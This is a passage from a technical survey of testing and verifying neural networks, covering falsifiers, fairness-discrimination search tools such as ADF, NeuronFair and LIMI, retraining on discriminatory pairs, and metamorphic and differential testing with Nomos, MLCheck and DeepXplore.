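The fifth benchmark, CIFAR-EQ, tested equivalence with 291 properties that compare two image classifiers, one with 62,464 neurons and the other with more than 588,000. The four general verifiers could not run on a pair of networks, and ReluDiff supported only simpler layers. PGD found the most violations, while three other falsifiers each found at least one that the rest missed. Disagreements were probably not very hard to find, because the two classifiers had different designs. Comparing a network with its compressed copy would be a harder test.

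The falsifiers' performance also varied widely across benchmarks. TensorFuzz did best on the ACAS Xu networks, which have five inputs, but found no violations in the DAVE networks, which have 30,000. DeepFool found 44 violations in the smaller DAVE network and none in the larger one, perhaps because the researchers kept its default settings. They recommend running many falsifiers in parallel and stopping at the first violation.

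These results are good evidence that attacks can find violations of properties other than robustness, even in large networks. They are weaker evidence about how attacks compare with verifiers, because the experiment counted only violations, not proofs, and ERAN's method cannot produce violations. Verifiers have also improved since 2021. For example, α,β-CROWN supports skip connections and networks with several parallel paths, so it can at least attempt problems like those in DroNet and CIFAR-EQ.

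In *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Kundu, Gon and Ray (2025) apply DNNF to physical systems under computer control, rather than to neural networks alone. They simulate a system many times, train a network to predict its behavior, and use DNNF to search that network for unsafe outcomes. The network only approximates the system, so they rerun every counterexample in the original simulator. If the simulator doesn't reproduce the unsafe outcome, they exclude that counterexample and search again.

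### Building the property into the network

Boetius and Leue extend the idea of a prefix and suffix to properties that compare several runs over the whole input space. An input network takes a point in a box and produces all the inputs that need comparing, and copies of the original network process them. A satisfaction network then combines the results into one number, which is zero or more if the property holds for those inputs and negative if it does not. They build the input and satisfaction networks by hand instead of training them, so both represent the property exactly.

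The input network is useful for testing monotonicity, for example. Testing whether a score rises with income requires a lower and a higher income. The input network takes any two incomes and orders them, using the identity max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b. Every point in the box therefore gives a valid comparison, so attacks and verifiers do not need to handle the ordering as a separate condition.

For fairness, the input network makes one copy of the applicant for each value of the protected attribute. The satisfaction network checks whether some class is the top choice for every copy. Applied to the toy lender, it computes

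t = max( min(h0 − 0.2, h1 − 0.2), min(0.2 − h0, 0.2 − h1) ).

The first minimum is positive if the lender approves both applicants, and the second is positive if both fall short of the threshold. At an income of 0.65, t is −0.05, and the negative value indicates discrimination. Unlike s, this formula covers both directions. But it treats ties differently. At an income of exactly 0.7, the lender denies group 0 and approves group 1, but t is zero and the pair passes.

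Boetius and Leue did not test their construction in experiments. They suggested α,β-CROWN as a promising verifier for it, because the combined network has several parallel paths.

Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025), in *The CAISAR Platform*, offer some evidence of what such constructions cost. CAISAR can automatically move parts of a specification into the network. The researchers tested this on ten ACAS Xu properties written in physical units. The networks expect rescaled inputs, so CAISAR added the rescaling to each network, much as DNNF does with its prefix. The problems were mathematically the same as before, but the verifiers handled them less well:

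- PyRAT proved six of the properties in their original form and only two after the change. It ran out of time on the rest.
- nnenum gave the same answers as before on seven properties and crashed on three.
- Marabou could not process the altered networks, because it does not support an operation that joins lists of numbers. Its Python version reported false counterexamples to three properties that hold.

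Part of this slowdown occurs because CAISAR edits networks to split the input into individual numbers, while verifiers are fastest when they process whole lists at once. DNNF's prefix is an ordinary layer, so it may slow verifiers less. Even so, mathematically equivalent problems can differ greatly in difficulty for a given tool.

Benchmark developers make similar changes by hand. In LinearizeNN, a competition benchmark about an aircraft taxiing on the ground, the permitted output depends on the input. The older query format could not express this dependence, so the benchmark's developers added a connection that carries the input past the network to the output, as DNNF does.

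### Agate's result in 2026

David Shriver, the DNNF paper's first author, entered a new verifier, Agate, in the 2026 competition. It uses a similar translation but combines all the cases of a property into one network instead of building a separate classifier for each. It then runs a simple attack and a simple proof method at the same time. The proof method calculates a range for each neuron and, if the ranges are too wide, splits the input region and tries again on the smaller pieces.

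Agate came last of the 13 tools, with a score of 0. Ladner and colleagues credit it with 254 proofs and list 955 results that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. Shriver attributes the poor performance partly to a last-minute bug in the code that prepared counterexamples for submission, and has since fixed it. Many of the 955 may therefore have been real violations that Agate reported incorrectly, so the score is weak evidence of whether the translation works.

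The number of proofs is more informative, because the bug did not affect them. Only one tool produced fewer than Agate. Agate's low count is probably due to its basic method of proof, since the strongest tools calculate much tighter ranges. Agate also could not yet read strict inequalities, so it would have rejected the loan query in the previous section, which contains one.

### Where the translation falls short

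The translation doesn't work for group fairness, because it makes every violation a single point in the input box, and no single point can show a difference in approval rates. An analyst who has a fixed table of applicants doesn't need to search for a violation, and can run the network on every row and count the approvals.

Requirements about behavior over time are also hard to express as robustness questions. The only benchmark that DNNF's algorithm could not express checks an adaptive cruise control over a series of steps. Shriver and colleagues suggest using one copy of the network for each step, but had not implemented this.

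When a property does translate, proving it can be much harder than finding a violation, because a verifier may not preserve the relationship between the copies. Suppose we want to prove that the toy lender never discriminates against group 1. For incomes from 0 to 1, h0 ranges from 0 to 0.5 and h1 from 0 to 0.6. A verifier that uses only these ranges cannot rule out an applicant for whom h0 is 0.5 and h1 is 0. No such applicant exists, because h1 is never below h0 at the same income, but the separate ranges leave out this relationship.

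Splitting the incomes at 0.7 solves the problem here, because the lender never approves group 0 up to 0.7 and always approves group 1 from 0.7. But a network with dozens of inputs may need a vast number of splits. Alberti and colleagues asked several verifiers to show that the outputs of two networks with five inputs differ by at most 0.125, and all of them timed out. Verifiers designed for equivalence avoid much of this work by tracking the difference between the networks directly. The "equal-to" keyword that Roy and colleagues describe helps only if the verifier has a method that uses it.

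Searching a large input region can produce unrealistic violations. In 2021, falsifiers found violations of all the MNIST and DroNet properties, which cover every possible image. But a violation of the DroNet property could be an image that no camera would ever record, just as a fairness search can return an impossible applicant. Some competition benchmarks address this by placing an image generator in front of the network. The search then covers a few numbers that control the generator, such as the distance to the car ahead, and every input to the network is a generated camera image. However, a proof applies only to images the generator can produce.

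Gradient-based attacks make small changes to numbers, but fairness data also includes categories, such as occupation and marital status, that cannot change by a small amount. Programmers usually represent each occupation by a separate input that is either 0 or 1. An attack may return an applicant with values of 0.4 for teacher and 0.6 for nurse, and the fairness violation may disappear when the tester rounds these values to a real occupation.

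The protected attribute is easier to handle, because each copy of the network can fix it at one value. However, the number of copies grows quickly when several attributes matter. Two sexes, five racial groups and nine age bands make 90 combinations, so Boetius and Leue's construction would need 90 copies of the network. Comparing two combinations at a time would require 8,010 separate problems, counting each pair in both directions.

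A suffix can require whole categories exactly by adding the condition that t − ReLU(2t − 1) is zero, which, for a number t between 0 and 1, is true only when t is 0 or 1. But the slope of this term always points to the nearer of the two values, so an attack tends to stay at the category where it started. The resulting problem can also be very hard. SAT ReLU, a competition benchmark, uses a similar technique to turn logic puzzles with up to 100 true-or-false variables into neural networks. For benchmarks of this kind, the competition entrant SobolBox replaces its usual search with one that tries whole values directly.

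## Searches for individual discrimination

The simplest way to look for a discriminatory pair is to invent an applicant, change only the protected attribute and compare the network's two decisions. Choosing which applicants to invent is hard, because even a table with a dozen columns allows far more combinations of values than a computer can try.

Researchers usually report how many people a tool finds whose decision changes under at least one other value of the protected attribute. Each person counts once, so the number is also a count of discriminatory pairs. Tools often find more of these people when testing age than when testing sex, partly because age has more values to try.

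### From random sampling to two phases

Galhotra and colleagues released a tool called Themis with their 2017 definition of causal fairness. Themis estimates their discrimination score by drawing each attribute at random from its allowed values and checking the resulting profile for discrimination. It doesn't use the cases it finds to guide later draws, so later tests are no more likely to find discrimination than earlier ones.

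This works well on the toy lender, which treats the two groups differently at 10 percent of incomes, so Themis would need about ten tries to find each case. If the group term in the lender's formula shrinks from 0.1g to 0.001g, the discriminatory band runs only from just above 0.699 to 0.7, and a sample of 1,000 random incomes misses it entirely 37 percent of the time.

Most networks in this literature have wide bands. *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports discrimination rates between 3 and 28 percent among randomly generated people, in six tests on three datasets. Even at 3 percent, a random sample of 100 people includes at least one case of discrimination more than 95 percent of the time, so random sampling is enough to show that these networks discriminate. Researchers built faster tools mainly to find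 thousands of pairs to add to the training data, which could make the network fairer.

Aequitas (2018) introduced a two-phase search. The global phase samples people at random, as Themis does. The local phase then makes small changes to the unprotected attributes of each discriminatory case found, because similar people are often discriminatory cases too. For the toy lender, a case at an income of 0.65 leads immediately to others at 0.64 and 0.66. Aequitas also tracks which attributes have led to new cases when changed, and changes those more often. Zhang and colleagues object that it keeps one such record for everybody, although an attribute that matters for one applicant may be irrelevant for another. They also found that Aequitas often generated the same people again.

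Another early tool, Symbolic Generation (SG), fits a small decision tree to the network's behavior around one person and uses a constraint solver to generate people who would follow other branches of the tree. It is slow, and a small tree can approximate a deep network poorly.

### How ADF searches with gradients

Zhang and colleagues' tool, Adversarial Discrimination Finder (ADF), replaces random sampling in the global phase with a gradient-guided search.

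1. ADF sorts the rows of the data set into clusters of similar people and takes starting points, or seeds, from each cluster in turn. This spreads the search over different parts of the data. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *MAFT*, describe the usual setup, which has four clusters.
2. It tries every other value of the seed's protected attribute. If any of them changes the decision, the seed is a find.
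3. If none does, ADF picks the altered version x′ whose output differs most from that of the seed x. These two are the most likely to end up on opposite sides of the decision boundary.
4. It calculates gradients g and g′ for x and x′. They show how a small rise in each attribute would change the network's loss, which is a measure of error. For each unprotected attribute a, ADF then applies the same change to both people:

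   x_a ← x_a + step · sign(g_a), if sign(g_a) = sign(g′_a); otherwise x_a stays the same.

5. It moves any value outside the allowed range back to the nearest allowed value and returns to step 2. After ten rounds without success, it abandons the seed.
6. In the local phase, ADF takes each find and changes one unprotected attribute at a time, up or down at random. It chooses attribute a with a probability proportional to 1 / (|g_a| + |g′_a|), which favors attributes with little influence on the output. Small changes to these attributes probably leave both decisions as they were, so the two people still get different ones.

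Zhang and colleagues illustrate the search with a man in the Adult Census data who works 40 hours a week and whose native country is missing. Changing his sex does not change the network's prediction. One step of the global phase raises his hours to 41, changes three other codes by one, and replaces the missing country, coded as 100, with country 39, the highest valid code. Changing his sex now changes the prediction. The local phase then picks weekly hours, which has a 61 percent chance of selection, and lowers it to 40. This gives a second case of discrimination, which differs from the first by one hour of work a week.

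Like the fast gradient sign method, an early adversarial attack, ADF changes inputs in the direction of the gradient's sign. It repeats these steps and moves values back into range, as PGD does. But ADF searches for a pair of inputs, whereas an adversarial attack searches for one. If ADF chose changes that moved one input towards the decision boundary and copied them to the other, both might cross it and still get the same decision. ADF therefore uses the gradients for both inputs and stops only when the two decisions differ. DNNF handles the same problem with a product network.

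Unlike an adversarial attack, which must keep its change too small to notice, ADF may move far from the seed as long as every value is allowed. It moves in whole units because Zhang and colleagues code each attribute as a whole number.

Suppose ADF searches the toy lender by moving income in steps of 0.05. From 0.82, where both groups get the loan, it moves to 0.77, 0.72 and then 0.67, where only group 1 gets it. ADF succeeds from every starting income above 0.5, which is half of all starting incomes, while random sampling succeeds a tenth of the time. At 0.5 and below, the score for group 0 is flat, so the two groups' gradients never share a nonzero sign and ADF doesn't move.

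With the narrow band, the same search from 0.82 fails because the step from 0.72 to 0.67 jumps over the band, and both applicants lose the loan in the same step. Steps of 0.001 would not jump over it, but ten rounds would then cover less than 0.01 of income. The gradient gives the direction of a step but not its size. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that large steps can skip discriminatory cases and small ones can fail to reach any, and they leave the choice of step size for non-categorical data to further research.

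The main experiment used six-layer networks trained on the Adult Census, German Credit and Bank Marketing datasets. Each tool generated 1,000 profiles in the global phase (600 for German Credit), then 1,000 neighbors for each discriminatory case it found there.

| Table and protected attribute | Aequitas: found | ADF: found | Aequitas: seconds per 1,000 | ADF: seconds per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
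| Adult Census, age | 6,045 | 256,980 | 173 | 59 |
| Adult Census, race | 4,737 | 139,179 | 129 | 66 |
| Adult Census, sex | 2,930 | 47,644 | 158 | 79 |
| Bank Marketing, age | 8,949 | 364,758 | 191 | 107 |
| German Credit, age | 38,479 | 233,664 | 176 | 65 |
| German Credit, sex | 4,996 | 73,497 | 156 | 103 |

SG took between 322 and 2,128 seconds for every 1,000 pairs it found. In a separate comparison lasting 500 seconds, ADF found about 6.5 times as many pairs as SG.

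ADF also works on classifiers that label online comments as toxic or harmless. Here the protected attribute is a word for a country, religion, race or ethnic group, and ADF replaces other words in the comment with similar ones. It found 2.68 times as many discriminatory comments as random replacement did. Using both versions of a comment also helped. In the global phase, ADF found 22 percent more discriminatory comments than one standard text attack and 18 percent more than another.

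### Flat gradients, hidden weights and systematic search

Most later tools keep ADF's two phases and are meant to fix a specific weakness. EIDIG (2021) speeds up the search by adding momentum, so that each step partly continues the previous one, and by recalculating gradients only every few steps in the local phase.

A search can also stall where the gradient is nearly zero. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *NeuronFair*, address this by starting the gradient calculation inside the network instead of at its output. The calculation then passes through fewer layers, so the gradient is less likely to fade. To choose where to start, their tool runs the network on many pairs of people who differ only in the protected attribute and measures how much each neuron's value changes. It selects the layer that changes most and the neurons that change most within that layer, then searches for people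 who increase the difference at those neurons. The tool also includes a few randomly chosen neurons and replaces them at intervals, which makes the cases it finds more varied.

Zheng and colleagues tested NeuronFair on five tabular datasets. On Adult Census, with sex as the protected attribute, it found 122,370 pairs, compared with 57,386 for EIDIG, 33,365 for ADF and 1,995 for Aequitas. It took 122 seconds to find 1,000 pairs, while ADF took 298. The exception to NeuronFair's lead was COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, where it found 11,232 pairs and EIDIG found 13,451. NeuronFair also cannot help when the chosen neurons are switched off, as the toy lender's only neuron is at an income of 0.30.

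NeuronFair can also test face detectors. Sex can't be edited directly in a photograph as it can in a table, so Zheng and colleagues trained a second classifier to recognize the sex of a face and altered the pixels slightly until that classifier's output changed. On one collection of faces, NeuronFair found 10,578 discriminatory images this way and ADF found 1,087. These images are weaker evidence of discrimination than a pair of records from a table. A small pixel change that alters the second classifier's output may not make the face look different to a person, so the detector may only be sensitive to small perturbations.

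ADF, EIDIG and NeuronFair all need the network's weights, which an outside tester often lacks. MAFT, Wang and colleagues' tool, follows EIDIG's procedure but estimates each gradient from the network's outputs:

estimated g_a = (f(x with a raised by h) − f(x)) / h

The method estimates the gradient by raising each attribute separately and running all the altered versions as one batch, which takes little longer than computing the real gradient. Wang and colleagues recommend a step size of h = 1 for attributes coded as whole numbers.

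A large h can even help the search. At an income of 0.46, the toy lender's score for group 0 and its true gradient are both zero. With h = 0.05, MAFT compares this score with the score at 0.51, which is 0.01, and estimates a gradient of 0.2. The score for group 1 also rises, so MAFT moves towards the band from a point where ADF would be stuck.

On 14 combinations of table and protected attribute, MAFT found 8 percent more pairs than ADF and was 71 percent faster. It found 6 percent more than EIDIG but was 16 percent slower. The differences in number between MAFT, ADF and EIDIG were not statistically significant. MAFT found nearly 15 times as many pairs as Aequitas, which, like MAFT, doesn't need the network's weights. MAFT does need the network's probabilities. For a service that returns only "approve" or "deny", Wang and colleagues suggest treating the decision as a probability of 0 or 1,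 which they describe as coarse. Most small changes to the input would then leave the output the same and produce a gradient estimate of zero.

All of these tools can miss a narrow band of inputs. Huang, Hong and Yu search more systematically in *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025). Concolic ("concrete and symbolic") testing runs a program on a real input and records the conditions that determine its path. In a ReLU network, each neuron adds a condition because it is either on or off. The tester then reverses one condition and uses a constraint solver to find an input that satisfies the new set of conditions.

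Huang and colleagues' tool, PyFair, applies this to a product network. For the toy lender with the narrow band, one list of conditions would be

x − 0.5 > 0, x − 0.5 ≤ 0.2, x − 0.499 > 0.2.

A solver finds an income between 0.699 and 0.7 directly, however narrow the band is. But it may have to search a separate path for each on-off pattern of the ReLU neurons. A network with 30 of these neurons has up to about a billion patterns, and the product network has twice as many neurons.

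The researchers first tested a simpler version, PyCT, which takes a real person's data and searches for a new value of the protected attribute. They ran it on 25 small networks for Adult Census, Bank Marketing and German Credit, with up to 1,500 people for each. PyCT found discrimination in 23 networks, and Fairify, a proof-based tool, found it in 19. Only PyCT found it in five of the networks, and only Fairify found it in one. But Fairify had a 30-minute limit, and PyCT took longer than that on two of the five networks where only it found discrimination. Successful PyCT searches took between 33 seconds and 10 hours.

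Four of the Bank Marketing networks had a measured discrimination rate of 0 percent when tested by repeatedly sampling rows and giving each person a random new age. PyCT found a discriminatory pair in all four.

PyFair can vary several protected attributes at once. It found discriminatory pairs in 15 of 17 networks, taking between 10 seconds and 11 hours. It can also prove that no such pair exists by exploring every path, but this is rarely feasible. Huang and colleagues built five networks that could not discriminate by age by cutting every connection from the age input. PyFair confirmed this for two of them within 30 minutes and ran out of time on the other three.

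### People who could not exist

ADF keeps each value within its allowed range but doesn't check whether the values make sense together, so it can return impossible applicants. In *Latent Imitator*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2023) argue that such cases may give a false picture of a network's fairness. Text searches have a similar problem. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the protected word is "African", and ADF changes who the comment is about by replacing "Jews" elsewhere in it with "Gypsies", as if the two were near-synonyms.

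Xiao and colleagues' tool, LIMI, searches among people who resemble the real data. It uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns from a table to turn a list of random numbers z into a plausible new row. LIMI then works in four steps:

1. It generates a million people and records the tested network's decision on each.
2. It fits a flat boundary w·z + b = 0 that roughly separates the approved people from the rejected ones in the space of random numbers.
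3. It moves each z straight onto this boundary in a single step, z₀ = z − (w·z + b)w, where w has length 1. It also takes a point on either side, z₀ + 0.3w and z₀ − 0.3w, in case the flat boundary is slightly off.
4. It turns these points back into people and changes the protected attribute of each.

People near the decision boundary are good candidates because a slight change can alter the network's decision about them. LIMI needs neither the network's weights nor a step-by-step search, and it is very fast once its GAN is trained, which took 13 minutes on average. In a one-hour test on Adult Census with sex as the protected attribute, LIMI found 86,065 discriminatory pairs, while NeuronFair found 12,791.

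Xiao and colleagues measured realism by comparing the examples each tool found with the real table, using the distribution of every column and the correlations between columns. On a scale where 100 percent is a perfect match, LIMI scored between 80 and 83 percent, ADF between 64 and 74, and Aequitas between 46 and 69. ADF probably does better than Aequitas because it starts from real rows. The score applies to the examples as a set, so a high score doesn't guarantee that every person in the set is possible. LIMI also needs enough data. Its flat boundary fitted the German Credit network much less well than the other networks, which Xiao and colleagues attribute to the table having only 600 rows.

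Randomly generated people can make a network look fairer than it is. Before any retraining, changing race altered the decision for 16 percent of the real people in Adult Census but only 7 percent of randomly generated ones. Changing age altered it for 27 and 11 percent, respectively. A tester who has the data can therefore get a realistic answer without a search, by checking every real row. A search is useful for people the dataset happens to leave out.

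Realistic test cases are harder to create when a network processes links between people, such as friendships or similar credit accounts. An invented person then needs plausible links as well as plausible attributes, and a change to one person can affect the decisions about others. Nasiri (2025) plans a tool for testing such networks in *Testing Individual Fairness in Graph Neural Networks*.

### What the number of pairs depends on

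A large count can come from a few discoveries and many near-copies of them. When Zhang and colleagues tested the global phase of ADF on Adult Census, with sex as the protected attribute, it found 334 pairs. The full search found 47,644, or about 140 for each pair from the global phase, and many of these may differ from one another by as little as working 41 hours instead of 40. Zheng and colleagues left out the local phase for photographs because the extra images would differ by only a few pixels and do little to improve the detector.

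The number of discriminatory inputs also depends on how precisely a table records values. If the toy lender's incomes have two decimal places, there are 10 discriminatory incomes, from 0.61 to 0.70. With four decimal places, the same lender has 1,000.

In Zheng and colleagues' results, NeuronFair was much better than ADF at finding new starting points and only slightly better at exploring around them. When each tool generated 1,000 different people in the global phase, again for sex in Adult Census, NeuronFair found 864 cases of discrimination and ADF found 261. In the local phase, starting from the same seeds, NeuronFair averaged 143 cases per seed and ADF averaged 128. Zheng and colleagues also checked how much of each tool's output lay close to the other's. By this measure, NeuronFair's cases were 1.38 times as diverse as ADF's, a much smaller lead than the total count suggests.

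The number of discriminatory inputs a tool finds also depends on how long it searches. Three studies tested overlapping sets of tools on Adult Census with sex as the protected attribute. Zhang et al. and Zheng et al. fixed the number of seeds and neighbors, while Xiao et al. stopped each tool after an hour. Only Xiao et al. tested ExpGA, which uses a genetic algorithm to combine and mutate inputs it found earlier.

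| Tool | Zhang and colleagues | Zheng and colleagues | Xiao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aequitas | 2,930 | 1,995 | 3,484 |
| ADF | 47,644 | 33,365 | 11,540 |
| EIDIG | – | 57,386 | 12,503 |
| NeuronFair | – | 122,370 | 12,791 |
| ExpGA | – | – | 40,877 |
| LIMI | – | – | 86,065 |

NeuronFair found 3.7 times as many pairs as ADF in Zheng and colleagues' study, but only 1.1 times as many in a later comparison that gave each method an hour. The gap was larger in the first study partly because NeuronFair had more time than ADF. At the speeds Zheng and colleagues report, NeuronFair's full search would have taken about four hours and ADF's just under three.

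The time limit doesn't fully explain the difference between the counts. At the speed Zhang and colleagues measured, ADF would find about 46,000 pairs in an hour, four times as many as Xiao and colleagues found with it. The studies used different computers and trained their own networks, which can differ greatly even with the same dataset and number of layers. For age in Bank Marketing, the discrimination rate among randomly generated people was 4.6 percent in Zhang and colleagues' network, 1.4 percent in Zheng and colleagues', and 25.8 percent in Xiao and colleagues'. A tool's count in one study is therefore a poor guide to how it would rank in another.

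In 2024, Wang and colleagues confirmed that gradient-guided tools find many more pairs than Aequitas, but they got a different ranking on speed. Zhang and colleagues had measured Aequitas as about half as fast as ADF. In the 2024 tests, Aequitas found more pairs per second than MAFT, which was faster than ADF, though the speed of Aequitas varied greatly from one test to another.

### Retraining on discriminatory pairs

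The developers of these tools often justify finding large numbers of people by saying they can be used to retrain the network. The usual method is to add some of them to the original data and train the network again. Each added person needs a label, which the search doesn't provide. According to Huang and colleagues, ADF and EIDIG choose this label by majority vote during retraining.

Zhang and colleagues retrained networks after adding 5 percent of the discriminatory pairs ADF found to the training data. Discrimination among randomly generated people fell by 57 percent on average, compared with 45 percent using pairs from Aequitas and 49 percent using pairs from SG. With ADF's pairs, the rate in Adult Census fell from 10.9 to 2.3 percent for age and from 3.1 to 1.7 percent for sex. Zheng and colleagues added 10 percent of each tool's pairs and report an average reduction of 87 percent for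 NeuronFair and 83 percent for ADF. The small difference suggests that the many extra pairs NeuronFair found did little to reduce discrimination further.

Xiao and colleagues found a much smaller benefit when they repeated the retraining. In six tests on four tables, retraining on the cases found by ADF lowered the rate of discrimination by 5 to 17 percent, and retraining on NeuronFair's cases lowered it by 6 to 27 percent. LIMI's cases lowered it by 46 percent on average, and by 33 percent among the real people in the tables. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on average.

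The amount of added data doesn't explain the gap. For race in Adult Census, Zhang and colleagues added about 7,000 of ADF's finds and reduced the rate from 9.8 to 6.2 percent. Xiao and colleagues added more but reduced it only from 7.1 to 6.5 percent. Xiao and colleagues attribute LIMI's advantage to the more realistic people it generates. This is plausible, but they didn't test realism separately from the other differences between the tools. In all three studies, the researchers' own tool performed best.

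Retraining a network on the discriminatory pairs these searches find does not reliably improve group fairness. Retraining on pairs from LIMI reduced the average gap in approval rates between groups by 10 percent, but retraining on pairs from NeuronFair or ExpGA sometimes widened the gap on the Adult Census and Bank Marketing datasets.

For some networks, a search may not be the best way to get training data. Zhang and colleagues compared retraining on the discriminatory examples ADF found with certified training, which penalizes a network during training for the worst change that a set of word replacements could cause. On the comment classifiers, retraining removed 60 percent of the discriminatory examples in a separate test set, and certified training removed 61 percent without using any examples from a search. A search is still useful for measuring discrimination before and after training.

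A repaired network also needs testing with methods other than the one that produced its training data. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) tests repaired networks with the search tools ADF, EIDIG, NeuronFair and GRFT, and with 100,000 randomly sampled people. Huang and colleagues used PyFair to examine an Adult Census network before and after repair. Retraining with ADF had lowered the network's sampled discrimination rate from 9.3 to 2.6 percent, and retraining with two versions of EIDIG had lowered it to 1.0 and 1.2 percent. PyFair still found a discriminatory pair in each retrained network, after four to seven hours of searching.

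## Searches for broken input relations and for disagreements between models

A tester can recognize a discriminatory pair without knowing which of the two decisions was right. The same is true of many other pairs of runs. If a lender refuses an applicant but approves the same person with a lower income, at least one of those decisions is wrong. A metamorphic test changes an input in a known way and checks whether the output changes as it should. The method comes from ordinary software testing. Christakis and colleagues give the example of a database query, which should never return fewer results when its conditions are loosened.

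A tester can also give two models the same input and compare their outputs. If an image classifier and its compressed copy classify the same photograph differently, the copy is not equivalent to the original.

### A language for relations between inputs

The fairness tools described so far mostly test a single relation. Christakis and colleagues wanted users to write their own, so they designed Nomos, a small language for k-safety properties. Suppose the toy lender records income as a whole number from 0 to 100 and returns 0 for a refusal and 1 for an approval. The requirement that a lower income never turns a refusal into an approval could read:

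```
input x1;
var v1 := getFeat(x1, 1);
var v2 := v1 - randInt(1, 10);
var x2 := setFeat(x1, 1, v2);
requires v2 >= 0;
output d1;
output d2;
{
  d1 = predict(x1)
  d2 = predict(x2)
}
ensures d2 <= d1;
```

Here x1 is an applicant and x2 is a copy whose income is lower by 1 to 10. The "requires" line excludes negative incomes, and the "ensures" line gives the relation that must hold between the two decisions. The block in braces is ordinary Python, so it can also run a model many times, as it does in the 20-safety property for the spacecraft.

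A compiler turns the specification into a program that repeats four steps:

1. Pick a random x1, usually from the test set, and calculate the other variables.
2. If the "requires" condition fails, start again.
3. Run the model on both inputs.
4. If the "ensures" condition fails, record the pair, unless the same random choices produced it before.

Christakis and colleagues wrote 30 properties for six data sets and ran 5,000 tests of each. They found violations of 24 properties. The table gives the counts for the neural networks, averaged over ten repetitions.

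| Task | Properties violated | Requirement with the most violations | Violations in 5,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting reoffending (COMPAS) | 7 of 12 | More misdemeanors must not lower the predicted risk | 620 |
| German Credit | 6 of 10 | A better credit history must not make credit less likely | 123 |
| Handwritten digits | 1 of 1 | If the blurred image gets the right answer, so must the sharp one | 22 |
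| Spoken commands | 1 of 1 | If the noisy recording gets the right answer, so must the clean one | 14 |
| Hotel reviews | 4 of 4 | More positive comments must not make the review seem more negative | 876 |
| Landing a simulated spacecraft | 2 of 2 | Raising the ground must not turn failures into landings | 3,335 |

The spacecraft count is weak evidence about ordinary landings, because the starting positions came from another testing tool. The digit and speech requirements are not purely metamorphic, since the tester needs the correct label to know when they apply.

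Whether a model breaks a rule depends on more than its training data. A decision tree trained on COMPAS never broke the misdemeanor rule, but it broke a similar rule about prior offenses 90 times. The network broke the prior-offenses rule less than once on average.

Passing these tests is weak evidence of good behavior, because a model can pass a test about a feature by ignoring that feature. For example, a model that rejects every loan applicant would satisfy a rule that a higher income must not turn an approval into a rejection. Of the six properties that no model violated, four concerned features that almost never affected the models' decisions.

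Some relations hold only approximately. DeepTest, a tool for self-driving software, adds rain or fog to photographs of a road. The steering angle should stay about the same, but a slightly different angle may be just as safe. Pei, Wang and colleagues, in *Bringing Engineering Rigor to Deep Learning*, describe DeepTest's rule:

(labelled angle − angle on the altered image)² ≤ λ · E

E is the network's average squared error on the unaltered images. A small λ causes many false alarms, and a large one hides real faults.

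Christakis and colleagues also used violations to train better spacecraft controllers. They ran ordinary training ten times, then ran it ten more times with some practice flights starting from positions that had exposed a violation. Among the highest-scoring controllers from each run, the change raised the average score from 207 to 229 and lowered the average number of violations from 22.7 to 18.4. They did not try this on the other tasks.

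### MLCheck

Nothing in Nomos steers the tests toward violations, so they can easily miss a rare one. Sharma, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *MLCHECK*, present a tool that searches for violations with a constraint solver, even when the tester cannot see inside the model. The user writes a property in Python as assumptions about the inputs and an assertion about the outputs. MLCheck then works as follows:

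1. It runs the model on random inputs and records the answers.
2. It trains a simpler model, either a decision tree or a small neural network, to imitate those answers.
3. It translates the imitation and the opposite of the property into logical formulas and asks the solver for inputs that satisfy both. A property about two runs needs two copies of the imitation.
4. It runs the real model on the solver's answer. If the violation is real, MLCheck saves it. Otherwise it adds the inputs and the real model's answers to the training data, and retrains the imitation once it has collected several such failures.

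Suppose an imitation of the toy lender approves group 0 above an income of 0.71 and group 1 above 0.62. The solver might return two applicants, one from each group, who both have an income of 0.705. The imitation approves only the applicant from group 1, but the real lender approves both, so MLCheck rejects the pair and uses it to correct the imitation. If the income were 0.65, the violation would be real, because the real lender also treats the two groups differently at that income.

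Every violation that MLCheck saves is therefore real. But if the solver finds none, it has ruled out violations only in the imitation. If the lender had the narrow discriminatory band from the previous section, a decision tree trained on 1,000 random applicants might never use the group label, and the solver would then find no violation.

Sharma and colleagues used MLCheck to search 12 classifiers for individual discrimination by sex. The classifiers were trained with six methods on Adult Census and German Credit. The better of MLCheck's two versions found the most discriminatory pairs in ten of them, although the rival tools could not process the format of two of these. SG found more in the other two. MLCheck's advantage was clearest on two classifiers trained with a method meant to prevent discrimination, where it found 81 and 121 discriminatory pairs, while SG and Aequitas found fewer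 than four in each.

Other tests covered properties that a single run can violate. One group of 36 tests checked whether classifiers' predictions agreed with facts such as "every actor is a person". MLCheck found violations in 17 of these tests, and Hypothesis, a random testing tool for ordinary software, found them in 12.

In a harder task, the researchers trained digit classifiers to give a chosen answer whenever certain pixels had set values. The tools had to find an image that contained this trigger but got a different answer. When the training data included 10,000 images with the trigger, MLCheck always succeeded if it used a neural network to imitate the classifier and never if it used a decision tree. A random tester also failed every time. The images had only 100 pixels, and Sharma and colleagues expect the solver to have trouble with images of thousands of pixels.

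### DeepXplore

Programmers have long tested compilers and other software by giving several programs the same input and comparing the results, a method called differential testing. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, brought it to neural networks. Their tool starts from an input x that several networks all put in class c. It picks one network, j, and changes x step by step to increase

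(sum of P_k(c) over the other networks k) − λ₁ · P_j(c) + λ₂ · n(x).

P_k(c) is the probability that network k gives to class c. The first two parts push network j away from the shared answer and keep the others there. The last part, n(x), is the output of a neuron that no earlier test has switched on, and including it makes the tests more varied. DeepXplore follows the gradient of the whole expression but makes only the changes that the user allows, which for photographs might mean brightening or darkening every pixel by the same amount.

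Pei and colleagues used DeepXplore to test three networks on each of five tasks, including steering a car and detecting malicious software. Starting from 2,000 inputs, DeepXplore found between 789 and 2,000 disagreements for each network. In one case, a network correctly steered left on one photograph but steered into a guardrail on a slightly darker version.

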